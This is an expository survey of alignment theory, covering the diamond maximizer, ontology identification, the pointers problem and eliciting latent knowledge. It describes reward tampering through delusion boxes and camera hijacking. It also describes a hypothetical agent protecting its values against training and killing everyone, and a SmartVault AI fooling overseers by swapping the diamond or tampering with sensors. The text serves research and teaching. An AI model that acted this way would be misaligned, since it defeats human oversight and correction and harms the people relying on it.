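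Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least one number for every combination of state and action. A maze with 100 squares and four moves would need at least 400, and a world with continuous positions would need infinitely many. With fewer numbers, the estimated values are arbitrarily wrong for some rewards, and a larger network does not help. Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 numbers were enough for navigation in a pixel-based environment with a huge number of states. The two results are compatible because Zheng and colleagues considered every possible reward, while navigation uses a very small family of rewards that depend only on position.

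### Which concepts serve unknown goals best

Ollivier worked out the best features for a system that can hold only d of them and does not know its future goals. The analysis covered three families of random goals, in which the agent must reach a random state, every state has a random reward, or a few rewards of random size are scattered about. The same features were best for all three.

The best features come from the dynamics of the environment. Let P be the transition matrix under some reference policy, and let Δ = Id − γP, with Id the identity matrix. Its inverse, Δ⁻¹, adds up where the policy leads over time. When outcomes are deterministic and γ is close to 1, the best features are the largest eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*, where the asterisk stands for the same process run backwards in time. These eigenfunctions vary slowly over the environment. When γ is close to 0, so that only the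 immediate future counts, fine-grained patterns are best. In general, the best features are the reward patterns for which the agent's choice of action matters most.

On this account, a far-sighted general-purpose agent should keep concepts for the large features of its environment that it can influence, and it will lose the most optimizing power on goals that depend on local detail. Ollivier makes strong assumptions, including that policies stay close to the reference policy, and he offers no algorithm for finding the best features. Human goals are also not random draws from any of his three families, so a goal like sweetness could depend on detail that all the best features smooth away.

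How much experience an agent needs to prepare for unknown goals also depends on its features. In reward-free reinforcement learning, an agent first explores without any reward, then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy for it without exploring further. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) compares two assumptions about a given list of d features. Under the "linear MDP" assumption, the features describe the world as well as the goal, so both the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of them. The weaker "linear Q*" assumption requires only that the best achievable value of each action be a weighted sum of the features.

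When the features describe the world, the agent needs a number of trial runs roughly proportional to d³H⁶/ε², where H is the number of steps in a run and ε is the accuracy required. The number of states does not matter, and the same data can be used for any number of later rewards, provided they are weighted sums of the features. Theorists call this feasible because the number of runs grows as a power of H, but for H = 30 the factor H⁶ alone is 729 million. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) claims that in such environments preparing for unknown rewards takes no more experience than learning a known one.

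With features that express only the best values, the number of runs must grow at least as fast as 2^H. Wang and colleagues proved this with a branching tree of two-way choices. Exactly one of the roughly 2^H paths leads to a special state, where one of two actions is right. The features don't indicate which path it is, and without a reward the agent has no reason to prefer that path. After 2^H/100 runs, there is a nine in ten chance that the agent has never seen the special state. If it hasn't, it can use the reward, once given, to identify the path, but it has to guess the last action.

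The same kind of environment is manageable if the agent sees rewards while it explores, because they guide the search, or if it has a simulator that it can start from any state, because it can then jump to the special state and try both actions. Features that can express the solution are therefore not always good enough for exploring before the goal is known, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the features may need to encode how the world works. This supports a distinction between learned concepts that form a world model and those that only rank moves for one familiar goal. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, does not fit neatly into either group because training shapes its model to predict rewards, values and moves.

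### Results for agents given new rewards

Researchers now call agents of this kind behavioural foundation models and test them on new rewards without retraining. Most of these agents still represent a goal as a weighted sum of learned features. *TD-JEPA* (2025) describes the usual training method, which prepares policies for all rewards that are such sums, so the features define the space of tasks. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same approach, in which the agent fits a new reward by linear regression on samples and then runs the matching policy. According to *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026), recent methods learn features in different ways but still depend on accurate linear fits.

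*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that fitting a reward by regression minimises the average error over all states in the data, which does not guarantee the best policy. An agent that pursues the fitted reward may spend its time in states that were rare in the data, where the fit is worse. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) tries to move beyond a weighted sum of features by encoding the task in stages. The features used in each later stage depend on the results of earlier stages, so the encoding as a whole is no longer linear.

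*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a 2023 result that forward-backward agents reached about 80 percent of the performance of the best methods trained to convergence on each task. Later comparisons are less uniform. Earlier papers had published inconsistent results on the same benchmarks, so Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven methods and tested them on new rewards in ten simulated domains. They included a simplified "one-step" version of the forward-backward method, which learns the successor measure of one fixed policy and improves on that policy once.

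| Domain | Forward-backward | One-step forward-backward | Best of the other five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant in a maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Manipulating a scene | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
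| Manipulating a scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1,000 in the walker, cheetah and quadruped domains. No method scores highest in every domain. At moving a cube, the forward-backward agents scored 2 and 3, while another method scored 30. Zheng and colleagues suspect that their method does badly there because a reward for a single goal state activates only one backward representation, while some other methods explicitly learn distances to goals. If they are right, those methods do better because their features suit that kind of goal.

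Some of the low scores in the larger domains may come from unstable training rather than from goals that the features can't express. Zheng and colleagues trained the original forward-backward method on a problem with three states and three actions, small enough to calculate the right answer exactly. It hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps, while the one-step version came within one part in ten million of its own target in 40,000.

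The tasks in these benchmarks are also ones that people would think to set, such as moving a body across the ground or a cube to a given place, so they test how well learned features cover ordinary goals that the agent did not train on. A grue-like reward or an exclusive or of two features would be a harder test. For a method that fits rewards with a weighted sum of features, it could be much harder than its short definition suggests.

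## The diamond maximizer: binding a crisp goal to an unknown world model

When an agent scores badly on a new reward, as the forward-backward agents did at moving a cube, it is hard to tell whether it plans poorly, its features lack the distinction that the reward depends on, or it has the distinction but doesn't use it to choose actions. The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment that rules out poor planning. In Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks for a description of a program that would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could if run on an enormous computer, which need not be possible to build.

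### The problem and what it leaves out

Yudkowsky measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. He treats any nucleus with six protons as carbon, regardless of its neutrons. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, measured along each atom's own path. An early version of the definition on Arbital said three neighbours, until a reader asked whether it should be four. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours form graphite, so an agent that followed the early version would have made graphite instead of diamond.

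The goal is deliberately simple, since diamond can be defined in one sentence. One common explanation of why alignment is difficult is that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down. If people can't specify an agent that makes diamond, even with unlimited computing power, that complexity is not the whole difficulty. A crisp definition should also prevent the agent from satisfying the wording in a way its designers never imagined, provided the definition has no such loophole.

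Several problems remain because the enormous computer is still a physical object. The agent has to understand that an anvil dropped on its computer would end its plans, and it has to trust any new agents it builds. It may also meet other agents that can predict its choices. Yudkowsky offers a simpler version, the "unreflective" diamond maximizer. Nothing in the world can damage its computer, it exchanges only sensor readings and motor commands with its surroundings, and it meets no agents of its own kind. He thinks the main difficulty left is ontology identification, which means linking a goal to a world model whose form the designers do not know in advance. One reader of the entry doubted that even this version would be much easier than the problem people really care about.

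An attempt at the unreflective version can fail because the agent lacks competence, a concept of diamond, or a binding. Competence is skill at predicting and planning. A concept, here, is something in the agent's model that varies with the amount of diamond in the world. A binding is whatever makes the agent score its plans by that concept.

### AIXI has the competence

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined mathematically, is AIXI-tl without the limits on program length and running time. It gives a program of length |q| bits a starting weight of 2^(−|q|), so each extra bit halves the weight. It drops programs that mispredict and chooses the action with the highest expected value under the remaining programs. Hutter showed that AIXI maximizes expected value and that no computer can run it.

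Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes out the calculation for a general class of agents that includes AIXI. If h is the history of actions and observations so far, its value at time t is

V(h) = w(|h| − t) u(h) + max over a of Σ_o ρ(o | ha) V(hao)

Here u(h) is the utility of the history, w discounts later times, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o after history h and action a. The programs affect the decision only through ρ, so anything else they model about the world has no effect on it. The goal enters only through u, which is a function of what the agent has done and seen.

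de Blanc noted an advantage of this design. The set of possible observations stays the same however the agent's theories change, so a goal defined on observations never needs translating.

A goal about diamond itself would need a rule for finding diamonds inside the programs, which AIXI-tl's designers lack. Arbital's entry on ontology identification, which Pärnpuu (2016) attributes to Yudkowsky in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes how hard finding them could be. One of AIXI's best predictors might work by simulating another universe, finding a superintelligent civilisation in it, and motivating that civilisation to forecast AIXI's sensor readings. A rule for counting diamonds would then have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, read its thoughts, and pick out an idea resembling diamond. Even then, it would work only if someone there had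 already worked out how much diamond AIXI's universe contains. AIXI has the competence, and its programs may contain the concept of diamond somewhere, but nothing binds the goal to that concept, and the programs vary so much that a general binding rule seems hopeless.

### Rewarding pictures of diamonds

AIXI can pursue a goal about what its camera shows, so a designer might reward it for seeing diamonds. Yudkowsky expects it to build a device that takes over the camera and plays pictures of diamonds. This would fully achieve the goal it was given, because the reward depends only on the camera image.

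Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a general version of this failure in 2011, and Hibbard reconstructs their argument. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Suppose the agent gives probability p to the box's existence and would average a reward of r without it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least p, because the box delivers the maximum every time. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The box is therefore the better choice once

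p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that could earn an average of 0.5 without the box prefers the box once it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists, and it can raise that probability by exploring. Ring and Orseau applied similar reasoning to agents that seek a one-off goal and to agents that seek to predict correctly. They found that agents rewarded for gaining knowledge would not consistently use the box. Hibbard cautions that the arguments are formal in style but are not complete proofs.

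In this case, the goal is bound to the sight of diamonds instead of to diamonds themselves. The error may not show while the agent is weak, because finding diamonds is then the easiest way to see them. The outcome gets worse as the agent becomes more competent, because it gains easier ways to produce the same image.

### AIXI-atomic

Yudkowsky's next design makes diamonds easy to find in the model. The programmers, who again know about atoms but not nuclei, restrict the agent's hypotheses to simulated universes of classical atoms. They choose the format, in which carbon is type 6 and each atom is followed by a list of its bonds. A short function can then count the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The agent, AIXI-atomic, runs this function on every future it considers. Yudkowsky also assumes the agent is given a rule for converting simulated light on the simulated camera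 into predicted sensor readings, so that it can learn from what it sees.

This might well work in a universe of classical atoms, but the real universe has nuclei and quantum fields, which none of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses describes directly. When quantum experiments produce results that classical atoms would not, the agent looks for the simplest atomic universe that fits them. Yudkowsky argues that this would be a universe containing a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe, where it believes the computer is, though he does not claim to know which actions it would take.

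The agent's probabilities and its goal produce this result jointly. The expected diamond from an action a is

Σ_w P(w) D(w, a)

where w ranges over possible universes and D is the amount of diamond. Imagine a second agent that can believe in quarks, and gives them odds of 999,999 in a million, but whose function D returns zero for any universe without fundamental carbon atoms. Those universes add the same amount to every action, so they cannot affect its choice, and the remaining one in a million decides everything it does. AIXI-atomic, which gives quark universes no probability at all, behaves in the same way. Yudkowsky says for this reason that AIXI-atomic cares only about diamond made of fundamental carbon.

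AIXI-atomic predicts the camera correctly using the imagined computer. It also has a concept of diamond and a goal firmly bound to it, but that concept applies to nothing in the real world. The model still contains the information about real diamond, as a pattern in the imagined computer's memory, but the function that counts type-6 atoms does not detect that pattern. Detecting it would require finding diamond inside an arbitrary program, which is the original problem again, now applied to the program the imagined computer runs. AIXI-atomic is therefore not guaranteed to exert even one bit of optimizing power toward real diamonds.

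A person in the same position would rebind the goal to six-proton nuclei, but none of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses contain such nuclei. This particular mistake is avoidable now that physicists know about quantum fields, but they have known for less than a century. Yudkowsky advises avoiding designs that break if today's physics is incomplete, or at least prominently marking the assumption that it is complete.

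### Proposed repairs

Yudkowsky suggests a hypothesis language between that of AIXI, whose hypotheses are too varied to search, and that of AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are too narrow to be true. It should be able to express any pattern of observations, yet have enough structure that designers know where to look. His example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a model that lists some variables and specifies which of them influence which from one moment to the next, and with what probabilities. In such a model a goal can refer to the cause of a picture, whereas "the cause of a picture" has no clear meaning inside an arbitrary program. Yudkowsky expects these networks to be able to imitate any computer with bounded memory. This generality is also a weakness, because the best network might imitate a computer that runs a very different model of the world.

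A richer language might have objects and categories built in. Designers could then hope that the hypothesis that best predicts the data already contains diamond as a category, say number 803,844 on a list they know how to read. The system would learn the concept, and the designers would only have to bind the goal to it.

One way to bind the goal to the model is by description. A program could search the model for things made of six smaller things of one kind, six of another and six of a third, each sharing parts with four similar things around it. The designers could run the search again whenever the model changed, but they would still have to guess roughly how the model represents atoms. Taken literally, this description fits only carbon-12, which has six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, so the search would miss the one natural carbon atom in about a hundred that has a seventh neutron.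 The definition in *Diamond maximizer* includes those atoms.

Another way is to bind the goal to the causes of labelled data. The designers show the agent pictures of diamonds and tell it to make more of whatever caused them. In theory this avoids the camera trick, since a picture pasted over the lens did not cause the original pictures. But the lamp, the camera and the photographer also caused them, so the examples have to vary enough that diamonds are the only cause they share. Yudkowsky adds a worry he credits to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. An agent that can reason about distant superintelligences has to consider that one of them might be simulating agents exactly like it. By predictably running such simulations, the superintelligence could make itself the most probable cause of the pictures, and so choose what the agent pursues.

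If a search finds several candidates, Yudkowsky would have the agent ask its programmers rather than pursue a mixture of the candidates. This helps only while the agent can still find its programmers in its world model. If its concept of a programmer also depends on carbon atoms being fundamental, it can no longer find its programmers after it discovers quarks.

These repairs still assume the agent's model has only one level of detail. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and would know that wings consist of atoms without tracking each one. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had proposed a formal account of reasoning with such multi-level models, even for unlimited computers. In his view, an account with only two levels would be major progress. He also points out that a working agent would run into trouble long before it discovered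 new physics, because it would find more efficient ways to represent diamond. Neural networks constantly change their internal representations during training, so this version of the problem is most likely to matter in practice.

Yudkowsky allows that designers might avoid the problem in practice. They could repair the binding as they went along if they could read changes in an agent's representations as fast as they happened, or if most changes left certain levels intact. Pärnpuu similarly observed that programmers in 2016 found it easier to intervene by hand than to build a system that reinterpreted its own goals.

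### Is the difficulty an artifact of the example?

A commenter on Arbital's entry argued that diamond is a misleading test case. It is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. Nobody expects to specify human values that way, so the method's failure matters little. Serious proposals work indirectly, by having the agent learn from its perceptions what words refer to, and whatever process first taught it the word "programmer" could teach it the word again under a new theory of physics. Six months and several discussions later, the commenter still held this view and reported that Bostrom had independently raised the same concern. According to the commenter, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, fell back on a subtler, unpublished justification when pressed.

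The objection succeeds against AIXI-atomic as a model of how anyone would build an AI, but it is weaker against the camera problem. An agent that learns the word "diamond" from perceptions must pick out something those perceptions have in common, and "whatever looks like this on the camera" fits the examples as well as "carbon bonded to four other carbons". Learning can supply the right concept, but something must still select it over others that fit equally well. The commenter conceded that "getting agents to actually care about stuff in the real world" is a real problem, but thought diamonds were a strange way to approach it.

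### Utilities computed from a learned model

Hibbard had already published a proposal for agents that learn models and pursue goals defined within them. He began with the example of his dogs, which were out of sight and silent. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared whether they were happy. He relied on his model of the house rather than on what he could see. A film on television changed what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs.

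His agent does the same in two steps. It first finds the single most probable model of its environment given its history, which is the program q that maximizes P(h | q) ρ(q), where ρ(q) is the program's prior probability. Let q₀ be that program and z a possible history of its internal states. The agent then computes

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) u_q₀(h, z)

The agent assigns a utility to each possible history of hidden states and averages these utilities, weighted by probability. Suppose one hidden yes-or-no variable records whether a sealed case contains a diamond, with utility 1 for yes and 0 for no. The utility of the agent's history of actions and observations is then its probability that the diamond is there. If the agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera, that history includes holding up the photograph. An agent with a good model attributes the image to that act, so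 the probability does not rise. Hibbard stresses that such a utility function must account for actions as well as observations. He supports his claim that these agents avoid self-delusion with two examples but no general proof.

The utility function must exist from the start, before the agent has learned any model, so Hibbard distinguishes environments by what the designers know about them. In chess they know everything and can write the utility function in terms of a ready-made model. If they know nothing, he says, a model-based utility function is impossible. Designers have partial knowledge of the physical world, so they write specifications, which may be text, images, sounds or mathematical descriptions, and the agent matches these to structures in its learned model. The agent first follows a separate training utility that rewards learning about its environment, then switches to the real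 goal. If a specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching.

Specifications bind the goal by description, so this approach meets the same difficulties as Yudkowsky's search for tetrahedral structures. It can also fail because the model lacks the concept. Hibbard's agent prefers the shortest programs that explain its history well. If the difference between glass and diamond has never affected its observations, the most probable program probably won't include a variable that separates them, and without that variable no specification can pick out diamond. The training period matters for this reason, but a general search for better predictions might not lead the agent to test its stones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the proposal, notes that the utility must depend on the agent's entire history because the model does. A single new observation can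 lead the agent to replace q₀, and the designers' specifications then have to match the new model too.

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy defines reward in terms of experiments. The agent never receives its reward directly, but at any moment it can estimate the reward by some experiment, which may use up resources. For example, an agent rewarded for real diamonds might have to scratch a stone or measure how well it conducts heat. Kosoy calls the reward an "instrumental reward function", gives two definitions of it and proves them equivalent. She also derives a regret bound, which limits how much reward the agent loses by having to learn about its environment.

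This is good evidence that an agent can pursue a goal with guarantees even if the goal is not a function of its observations so far, as long as some experiment bears on it. The fate of a missing person whom nothing could ever trace would not meet this condition. Diamond easily does, but a designer still has to specify the reward, and an agent that could measure only hardness would pursue hardness rather than diamond.

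### Training the concept first

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed letting ordinary machine-learning training build the concept of diamond, then using reward to make the system's decisions depend on it. Nobody would write a definition of diamond or search the model for the concept. He presents this as a plausible story with invented details, not a forecast.

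In Turner's story, a large network first learns to predict images, text and other data, then learns to control a robot by imitating people. Both datasets contain more diamonds than usual, and some of the people are walking towards diamonds because they want them. This training should give the network a feature that responds to diamonds roughly as a person's concept does. Reinforcement learning then rewards the robot whenever it approaches a diamond. Turner argues that the smallest weight change that explains the reward adds a rule like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it", because the network already computes whether a diamond is nearby.

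An attraction to sapphires, or to shiny objects in general, would explain the early rewards almost as well as an attraction to diamonds. To rule these out, Turner would also put the robot in front of sapphires, chairs, small objects and white shiny things, and penalise it for approaching them. Researchers could inspect the network's features and arrange the scenes until only the diamond feature separated the rewarded cases from the others. He wants to do this early, before the robot understands that it is in training, because it could then behave well for that reason alone.

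Harder tasks follow, such as winning simulated chess games and solving mazes, each with a diamond at the end. The diamond feature keeps contributing to success, so training keeps it even as the network's other concepts grow more sophisticated. Turner would also offer the agent gambles, penalizing it for taking two certain diamonds and rewarding it for taking an even chance of five. The gamble averages 2.5 diamonds, so this pushes the agent towards caring about the expected number. Eventually the agent becomes clever enough to understand its own training and protects its interest in diamonds, since losing that interest would lead to fewer of them. In the story it also kills everyone, which Turner accepts because the exercise aims only at diamonds.

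The account rests on Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is a poor guide to what an agent wants, because reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". AIXI computes the reward it expects and maximizes it, whereas Turner's network never has to represent reward and acquires habits of thought that happened to precede reward. He calls these habits shards, meaning influences on decisions that particular situations activate.

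Turner also thinks his agent would not search for an object that activates its diamond feature more strongly than any diamond does, which would be another form of the delusion box. Someone who wants to spend time with friends does not plan to hallucinate them, because they can foresee that they would still be alone. His agent likewise judges a plan by what its present model predicts, and that model predicts no diamonds from such a search. Hibbard's agent resists the photograph for much the same reason. The argument requires a model good enough to tell the two outcomes apart, and Turner accepts that an agent might drift a little towards such inputs by accident.

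A commenter on the proposal pointed out that it depends heavily on the order of learning, because the diamond habit has to form first and then crowd out its rivals. The commenter was unsure that large networks work like this, since each update changes them only slightly and may strengthen every feature that would have helped. In that case, "approach shiny things" would grow along with "approach diamonds" wherever the two agree.

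Turner lists how the concept and the habit form among his open questions, and thinks researchers could study both in existing models. In his design, the concept comes from pretraining and the binding from reward, while competence grows alongside them. The goal therefore never lies outside the agent's concepts. Turner tries to ensure this before the agent becomes capable, so the proposal is not evidence that an agent could pursue a goal its concepts did not express.

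### Soares's objections and Turner's answers

Nate Soares of MIRI replied within days of the proposal. He first argued that a robot trained only on diamonds would not learn to think, and that tasks demanding thought would also reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently, which the agent would come to value too. Turner answered that the chess games and mazes were there to demand thought, and that other values did no harm so long as the diamond one was strong. He also suggested that imitation may already supply most of the skills a capable agent needs, leaving reward to arrange them better. Simple statistical formulas often beat human experts in this way, because experts notice which factors matter but weight them badly.

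Soares also doubted that the binding would attach to diamond. He expected it to attach to a collection of near misses, such as glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, and being near diamonds rather than there being more of them. Turner agreed that this was one of the likeliest ways for the plan to fail, but he questioned why the near misses would replace the interest in diamonds rather than accompany it. He considered this an open research question that fairly simple measures might settle. The last of Soares's examples is the hardest to train away, because every reward in the story arrives when the robot is near a diamond. Penalties for approaching sapphires don't separate "near a diamond" from "more diamonds exist". The gambles might separate them if the agent never gets close to the diamonds it wins.

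Their sharpest disagreement was about reflection, the stage at which the agent examines its conflicting motives and settles what it wants overall. Soares held that the result is very sensitive to how the agent resolves the conflicts, and that a strong motive can lose. For example, someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over. Turner replied that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds would reject any resolution that produced none. He granted that this needed much more careful work, including a mathematical theory of bargaining among values. His argument assumes that diamonds still dominate when the bargaining starts, which is part of what Soares doubted. The agent's concepts may also shift during reflection. Turner's example is a system that believes it is a robot and then discovers that it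 runs on many servers, which makes it unclear what being near a diamond would mean for it.

Finally, Soares argued that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had posed it to teach people how to aim a mind at one chosen target, in theory and with unlimited computing power, not to get a program that makes some diamonds among other pursuits. Soares later explained that he expected the first advanced AIs to be tangled, with no tidy place for a goal, and that the diamond problem was meant to draw attention to how one might build something cleaner.

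Turner largely accepted the description but rejected the aim of building a pure diamond maximizer. His original text already called such agents "anti-natural", and in December 2022 he added a note at the top saying that the story was not trying to produce one. He thought MIRI had chosen the wrong subproblem, and that assuming unlimited computing power leads people to imagine agents that search every possible plan for the highest score, a design he considered close to impossible to align. He compared his proposal to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even from someone who can't say how the resulting network works. The comparison is somewhat too favorable, because engineers can test a vision system on pictures it has never seen, but no earlier test reproduces the change in the agent's own understanding that the binding in Turner's story has to survive.

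## The pointers problem: goals stated in someone else's concepts

Diamond can be defined in one sentence, so designers at least know what they want a system's goal to refer to, but most of what people want has no such definition. The family that asked a care robot to keep their grandmother contented can express what they want only in words whose meaning comes from their own model of the world. A pointer is whatever makes a goal refer to one particular thing in the world or in another mind's model. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that nobody knew how a pointer to human values could work, and that this was the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

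### Valuing things that nobody observes

Wentworth sets human irrationality aside by replacing the person with an ideal agent. The agent has a causal model, a network of variables X much like the ones Yudkowsky suggested for the diamond maximizer. It chooses the action a that maximizes

E[ u(X) | a ]

Here u assigns a score to the values of the variables, and E averages over the agent's uncertainty. The agent observes very few of these variables directly, so nearly everything u depends on is latent. People, for example, infer trees and cars from light and sound.

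The agent can act only on its estimate of its utility u, but it wants the variables that determine u to have good values, just as people want their friends to be happy and not merely to look happy. Those variables are part of the agent's own model. A helper with a different model may not have them, and the physical world isn't divided into them either. Wentworth therefore calls talk of his values "actually being satisfied" a type error, meaning that it gives a function the wrong kind of input.

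A helper that plans with the person's model inherits the person's mistakes about how the world works, but if it plans with its own, better model, u may not be defined there. The pointers problem is to work out which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the agent's latent variables, if any do, and what "correspond" means.

In one of Wentworth's cases, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country the news rarely covers. The person sees nothing wrong in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as the others. When pictures from another world include news photographs of mass graves, the person ranks it low. The AI concludes that people want to avoid mass graves in the news, so it learns to prefer unreported killings to reported ones. It has fitted the rankings correctly,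 but they reflect only what the person could estimate from the pictures, while the person cares about the killings whether or not the pictures show them.

One fix is to describe the AI's possible actions and ask people to rank those instead, but this works only if people can predict the results. They have too little time and memory to trace all the effects, and their models of the world may give wrong predictions anyway. Their models may also leave out some actions entirely, as a premodern thinker's would have left out genetic engineering.

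An agent can also value the happiness of a stranger it will never meet or even think about. Suppose u is the sum of everyone's happiness, and an action affects only one person. The agent can compare its options by that person's happiness alone, without calculating the rest of the sum. Its model can produce variables on demand, much as a short computer program can define an infinite list and compute only the entries requested. An observer could not learn from the agent's behaviour that it values the stranger's happiness, because none of its choices affect the stranger. Two people might act identically although only one of them cares about distant strangers. This difference would matter if an AI that had learned from their behaviour could affect those strangers.

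Wentworth's hardest case is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. Believing that the ghosts are happy would not satisfy this person, but no variable in an accurate model matches the ghosts' happiness, so a helper has no target to optimize.

### Having the concept and pointing to it

A commenter on the essay doubted that the problem would last, because an advanced AI will understand English very well, so its model will contain whatever people's words refer to. Wentworth replied with the example of an AI whose training has led it to maximize how often he presses a button. He promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he means and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until he has pressed the button.

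The commenter answered that this combines two problems. Suppose someone talks with an alien until both agree on what human happiness is, but the alien still doesn't care about it. They have found the matching concept, and the remaining problem is motivation. Wentworth agreed that the existence of a matching concept is only one part of the pointers problem. But he held that the designers still have to specify the concept precisely enough to use it, whether by command, by labelled examples or by finding the right neurons. Otherwise the system may pursue something that only resembles it.

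A system without the concept steers only weakly towards what the person wants, as the fruit robot does with sweetness. If the system has the concept but its goal points to something else, it can steer with full skill towards the wrong thing.

### Who decides what a concept refers to

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, has distinguished several difficulties within it. People lack the processing power to evaluate their own values fully, so someone has to say what a better evaluation would be. Their behaviour is also consistent with many different sets of values. Armstrong showed that favouring simple explanations does not solve this, because a theory that reverses someone's values and assumes they consistently choose badly can be just as simple as the correct theory. A system that aims to satisfy people may also change them so that they become easier to satisfy. It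 could avoid this by always serving people as they currently are, but its goal would then shift whenever they changed their minds.

Demski uses depression to illustrate the mismatch between concepts. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes sadness, poor sleep and other symptoms. Many psychologists think it is instead a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might model all these links in detail and have no variable for depression, while people who can't grasp the links want depression gone. The AI should not aim to convince them that depression is gone, and it would do worse if it replaced its detailed model with theirs.

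Wentworth looks for the best translation between the two models, while Demski would start from the person's point of view. People can come to believe that someone else tracks a thing better than they do. For example, a person might trust a psychiatrist with a prizewinning new theory of depression over their own judgement of how depressed a friend is, even without understanding the theory. Demski therefore proposes that an AI should pursue people's values using models that, by those people's own standards, track what they care about. The AI's estimates have to match what people care about, because an AI that aimed only to match people's estimates would learn to fool them.

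In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski also argued that designers should not impose a general rule for matching concepts. For example, an AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese will make plans that a person has good reason not to trust, even if it has that person's values exactly right. Demski concluded that an AI should learn how people form beliefs as well as what they value. Because he considers people's actual beliefs badly flawed, he wants the AI to learn the way of forming and revising beliefs that they would endorse on reflection.

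That gives him an answer about ghosts. People have often discovered that something they valued does not exist, and they have views about better and worse ways to respond. Demski strengthens the case by imagining someone whose reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives all refer to the ghosts of their ancestors. If this person learned that there were no ghosts, they would not trust their own first reaction. The AI should not treat that reaction as their true values either, but should help them think the matter through.

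A commenter on Demski's account thought the danger was smaller than it looks, because most of a person's motives, such as protecting their family, don't depend on ghosts and would survive learning that ghosts don't exist. Another noted that someone who lights incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in or because they like the smell, so part of the goal may concern something real. These points make it unlikely that all of the person's goals would collapse, but they don't settle how much incense the AI should light.

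Wentworth agreed that the person's own reflection should handle cases like the ghosts, but he still expected a general method for matching concepts that would report an error when nothing matched. He thought such errors would be rare. Under Demski's answer, an AI would still need a pointer to the way of revising beliefs that a person would endorse, because that is itself latent. He accepts this because a small, early goal of working out what people value may be easier to get right than the values themselves, and a system that has understood that goal can help correct later mistakes.

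### Training a system to report what it knows

A problem similar to the unreported genocide arises in machine learning when people train a system on their own judgements. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. An AI runs it using a network that predicts, from camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, what the camera will show next. The AI searches for sequences whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

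In that case the matching concept almost certainly exists, because the predictor could not forecast footage from a tampered camera unless its calculation somehow reflected the tampering. People also understand the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the core difficulty in its announcement as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

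The simplest plan is to add a second output to the network, a "reporter" that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on simple scenes where they are sure of the answers and hope it also answers honestly in scenes where they are not. To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities.

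One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the person's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has one variable for where the diamond is. The translator would check the points, find the diamond and answer. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

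The two reporters give the same answers on every scene that people judge correctly, so both fit the training data equally well. They differ only when a plan would fool people, which is when people need the reporter. If the people who label the scenes sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

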